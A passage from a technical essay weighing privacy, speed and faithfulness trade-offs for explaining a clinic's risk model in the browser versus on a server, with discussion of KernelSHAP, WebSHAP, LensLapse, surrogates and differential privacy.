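Batching speeds up local explanations too, because it spreads the browser's fixed delay over many runs. One component of Yang and Liu's DNA model took 2.3 ms to process one row but only about 22 ms to process 1,024. At that rate, 2,072 rows would take about 45 ms in batches, instead of nearly 5 s one at a time. The clinic's model is much smaller. Even with a hidden layer of 32 units, it would need fewer than a million multiplications for all 2,072 runs, which a phone can do in a few milliseconds.

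Running the explanation software on the device and the model on the server exposes the visitor's answers to the company and becomes slow with more reference patients. The device uploads altered copies that mix the visitor's answers with those of the reference patient. The company knows the reference patient's answers, so it can easily pick out the visitor's. With 100 reference patients, KernelSHAP needs 207,200 rows, and the upload grows to about 10 MB, which takes about 8 s.

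### The reference data

Explanation software also needs reference data, and a local version has to send that data with the page. The SHAP documentation says that for small problems the reference data can be the whole training set. That advice is reasonable for an analyst working inside the hospital, but following it on the clinic's page would send all 1,000 patients' records to every visitor.

LIME can work from summary statistics instead of individual records, but those statistics include the minimum and maximum of each feature. In patient data, for example, the maximum age is a real patient's age, and if it is 103, people in the town may know who that patient is.

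An invented reference patient based on published health statistics avoids both problems. If the company wants to use its own patients' averages, it can add noise to them. For ages between 20 and 100, replacing one of 1,000 patients changes the average age by at most 80 ÷ 1,000 = 0.08 years. A standard method for differential privacy adds noise with a typical size of 0.08 ÷ ε. At ε = 1, this noise would hardly change the chart, although publishing twelve averages uses more of the privacy budget than publishing one.

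### Explanation tools that run in a browser

*WebSHAP* (Wang and Chau, 2023) brought KernelSHAP to the browser. Its demonstration explains a loan model with 16 inputs, trained on data from the lending company LendingClub. The applicant enters financial details, and the page calculates the likelihood of approval and draws a bar chart explaining it, without sending those details to a server. The reference is a single row of each feature's median, so the page doesn't contain any applicant's record.

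The tool uses the graphics chip to multiply matrices. In Firefox on a MacBook, multiplying two matrices with 2,134 rows and columns took about 600 ms with the chip and 18 s without it. These times are a poor guide to how long a chart takes, because that multiplication needs nearly 10 billion steps, while an efficient solver can set up KernelSHAP's equations for twelve features and 2,072 rows with about 300,000 multiplications.

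Wang and Chau also found that their tool was slower than the ordinary Python version, especially with many reference rows, mainly because the loan model ran more slowly in the browser. They discuss several limitations, including the instability of such explanations, but not the loss of model confidentiality, even though a bank that used this design would give its credit model to every applicant.

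*LensLapse*, a tool from researchers at Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology, examines language models in the browser using a technique called the logit lens. This technique applies the model's final output step to the activations after each layer, which shows the token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. The tool can repeat this for versions of the model saved during training. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", a model with 70 million parameters first ranked "Tokyo" highest after 8,000 training steps. "Tokyo" was not ranked highest for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, but it later returned to the top.

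The table gives the average time for an eight-token prompt in Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, running on an Apple M1 Max with the model already loaded.

| Parameters | With WebGPU | With WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 63 ms | 66 ms |
| 70 million | 70 ms | 127 ms |
| 160 million | 134 ms | 316 ms |

These times are short partly because the logit lens needs only one run of the model. If KernelSHAP ran the 70-million-parameter model 2,072 times at 70 ms each, it would take 145 s, the same time as the separate server calls. Running a large model locally therefore does not guarantee a fast explanation.

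The times also leave out the download, because the researchers loaded the weights from the same computer. One saved version of the 70-million-parameter model is 142 MB, which takes 23 s to download at 50 Mbit/s. A new prompt runs through all 20 versions available for live use, so a first-time visitor would have to download about 2.8 GB, taking more than seven minutes at that speed. Firefox was much slower than Chromium, at 1.4 s per prompt for the same model.

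The researchers timed models of up to 160 million parameters in the browser and currently support models of up to about 600 million there. Larger models need precomputed results or separate software, which can run on the user's own computer. Of the eight other interactive tools for examining language models that the paper compares, only a teaching tool for GPT-2 runs the model in the browser. The researchers also warn that predictions from intermediate layers can be an unreliable account of how a model works, even when the tool calculates them correctly.

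### Explaining a compressed copy

Storing a local model's weights in fewer bits speeds up the download, but the page then explains a slightly different model. *LensLapse* tested two 8-bit versions of the 70-million-parameter model, whose final predictions matched the original's in 52% and 71% of cases. Storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32 preserved every top prediction in the test, at twice the file size.

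8-bit compression does not always cause this much error. Yang and Liu used a different 8-bit format for their DNA model, and its top prediction in Chrome matched the reference 92.6% of the time. A 4-bit version matched it 85.5% of the time. Two correct versions of the uncompressed model, which differed only in how they rounded, agreed 95.7% of the time, so the 8-bit format added little error. The same compressed files gave almost the same agreement outside the browser, so the loss came from the compression rather than the browser. A developer should measure this loss for the exact file the page will use.

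If the server computes the score with the full model and the device computes the explanation with a compressed copy, the explanation chart may not match the score. The clinic's risk model is small enough to ship to the device uncompressed.

### Four designs for the clinic's page

The company can run everything on an ordinary server, run everything in the browser, keep the model on a server and ship a surrogate for explanations, or use a sealed server. In the table, faithfulness is how accurately the chart describes the model that produced the score.

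| | Ordinary server | All local | Server model, local surrogate | Sealed server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained record | Weak: the company receives the answers and has the chart | Strong: the answers and chart can stay on the device | Weak: the company receives the answers, though not the chart | Fairly strong: the operator should be unable to read either |
| Training records | Fair: limits on outputs apply | Weak without private training | Weak to fair: nobody can limit attacks on the surrogate | Fair: limits on outputs apply |
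| Model confidentiality | Fair: outputs can still reveal the model | None | Weak: every visitor gets an approximate copy | Fair: outputs can still reveal the model |
| Delay | About 70 ms | A few milliseconds after the page loads | About 70 ms for the score, then a few milliseconds | About 220 ms at first |
| Faithfulness | High | High, unless compressed | Depends on the surrogate | High |

The sealed server takes longer at first because the device has to check it before sending the answers. It also makes attacks on the model harder to spot, since the company cannot read the requests. The sealed software would have to enforce query limits itself.

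The local surrogate offers little privacy because the company's server still needs the visitor's answers to calculate the score. If the page also used the surrogate to calculate the score, the answers could stay on the device, but this would be the all-local design with a less accurate model.

A surrogate lets visitors try out changes in private. Someone could see what happens to the chart at ten cigarettes a day, or at none, without sending each attempt to the company. But the company gives away a model that it has trained to imitate its own.

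The surrogate can also give the wrong reasons. Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries to train copies of a model of census data, and the copies agreed with the model about 93% of the time. If the clinic's surrogate did equally well, about 700 out of 10,000 visitors would get a chart that explained the opposite of the server's decision. A company can query its own model as often as it likes, so its surrogate might do better, but one simple enough to explain easily may miss some of the model's behaviour.

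A surrogate can make the same decisions as the real model but produce a different explanation for them. Suppose every patient with high blood pressure in the training data takes tablets for it, and nobody else does. The real model adds 4 points to the risk score for high blood pressure and 4 for taking the tablets. A surrogate that adds 8 points for the tablets alone gives all of these patients the same risk as the real model. However, its chart shows a long bar for the tablets and none for blood pressure, and a patient who misunderstood the chart might stop taking the tablets.

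The company can measure both kinds of error by computing the two charts for the same 1,000 test patients. It should count how often the decisions differ, and how often the three longest bars differ when the decisions agree. It should count patients near the referral threshold separately, because a small difference in score can change their decision.

The page can also catch some errors as they happen by comparing the surrogate's score, which is the sum of its bars and its average output, with the server's score. If the server reports a risk of 25% and the chart adds up to 21%, the page can request a chart from the real model on the server. This request reveals no new answers, because the server already has them. But if the server can compute charts, the company could compute all of them there and not ship a surrogate.

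### The clinic's choice

If the clinic's risk model is a simple weighted score, the all-local design is best. Keeping the model on a server would do little to protect it or the training records, because competitors can recover its thirteen numbers from the scores. Local inference benefits the privacy of the visitor's answers most, and the calculation takes almost no time.

The company should meet four conditions before release:

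- The model has passed a membership audit, preferably after private training. If it fails, moving it to a server is not enough.
- The page contains no patient records. It calculates the bars from the weights and an invented reference patient.
- The page shows exact bars on the screen but leaves them out of emailed and stored copies.
- The page does not send the chart to the chatbot without asking. A visitor who asks why the smoking bar is so long might otherwise send the whole chart to the server that runs the large language model. The page could answer common questions with prepared text instead.

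### When another design is better

**If the model is already public**, the all-local design gives away nothing new, because competitors and attackers already have the weights. Visitors can also check the chart with their own software. If the company has tuned the model on private data, however, the tuned weights are not public and need a separate decision. A public model that is too large for the device can run on a sealed server to protect the visitor's answers.

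**The company trained the model on few patients.** Suppose the training data came from 50 people with a rare heart disorder. An audit could miss a serious leak, because even if an attack identified none of the 50, its true success rate could be as high as about 6%. Private training would also harm the model more, because it needs more noise to give the same protection with fewer patients. For example, replacing one of 50 patients can change the average age by 1.6 years, 20 times as much as with 1,000.

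Running the model on a server at least lets the company withdraw it if somebody invents a better attack. The server should return only a coarse score and a short list of reasons. A sealed server would also protect the visitor. These measures may not be enough for a model with only thirteen parameters, so the company may have to collect more data or not release the model.

Another option is to train the model on synthetic (invented) patients. In *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease*, Duarte, Bhawsar and colleagues (2026) built a web page that uses a person's past diagnoses to predict future ones and the age at which each might occur. The page runs Delphi-2M, a published type of disease-prediction model, entirely in the browser. Duarte and colleagues trained their version on 7,144 synthetic patients released by the model's original developers, who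 had trained theirs on about 400,000 real medical histories.

The project shows that a medical model of this kind can run in a browser, but Duarte and colleagues say its accuracy is limited and does not match the original's. They give no timings. Synthetic data still needs a privacy test, because a program trained on real patients' records may reproduce some of them.

**The model would be costly to replace.** Suppose the company used 200,000 scans that doctors had labelled to train a model that reads heart ultrasound videos. It should keep this model on a server, preferably a sealed one because the videos are sensitive, and should not ship a surrogate that closely imitates it.

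The choice of explanation method then matters more for speed. If one run keeps a chip fully busy for 200 ms, batching saves little, and KernelSHAP's 2,072 runs would take about seven minutes. Integrated Gradients' 50 steps would take at least 10 s. A single gradient would probably take less than a second, but showing exact gradients helps competitors copy a model. The company could use the gradient internally and show the doctor only which broad region of the image mattered most.
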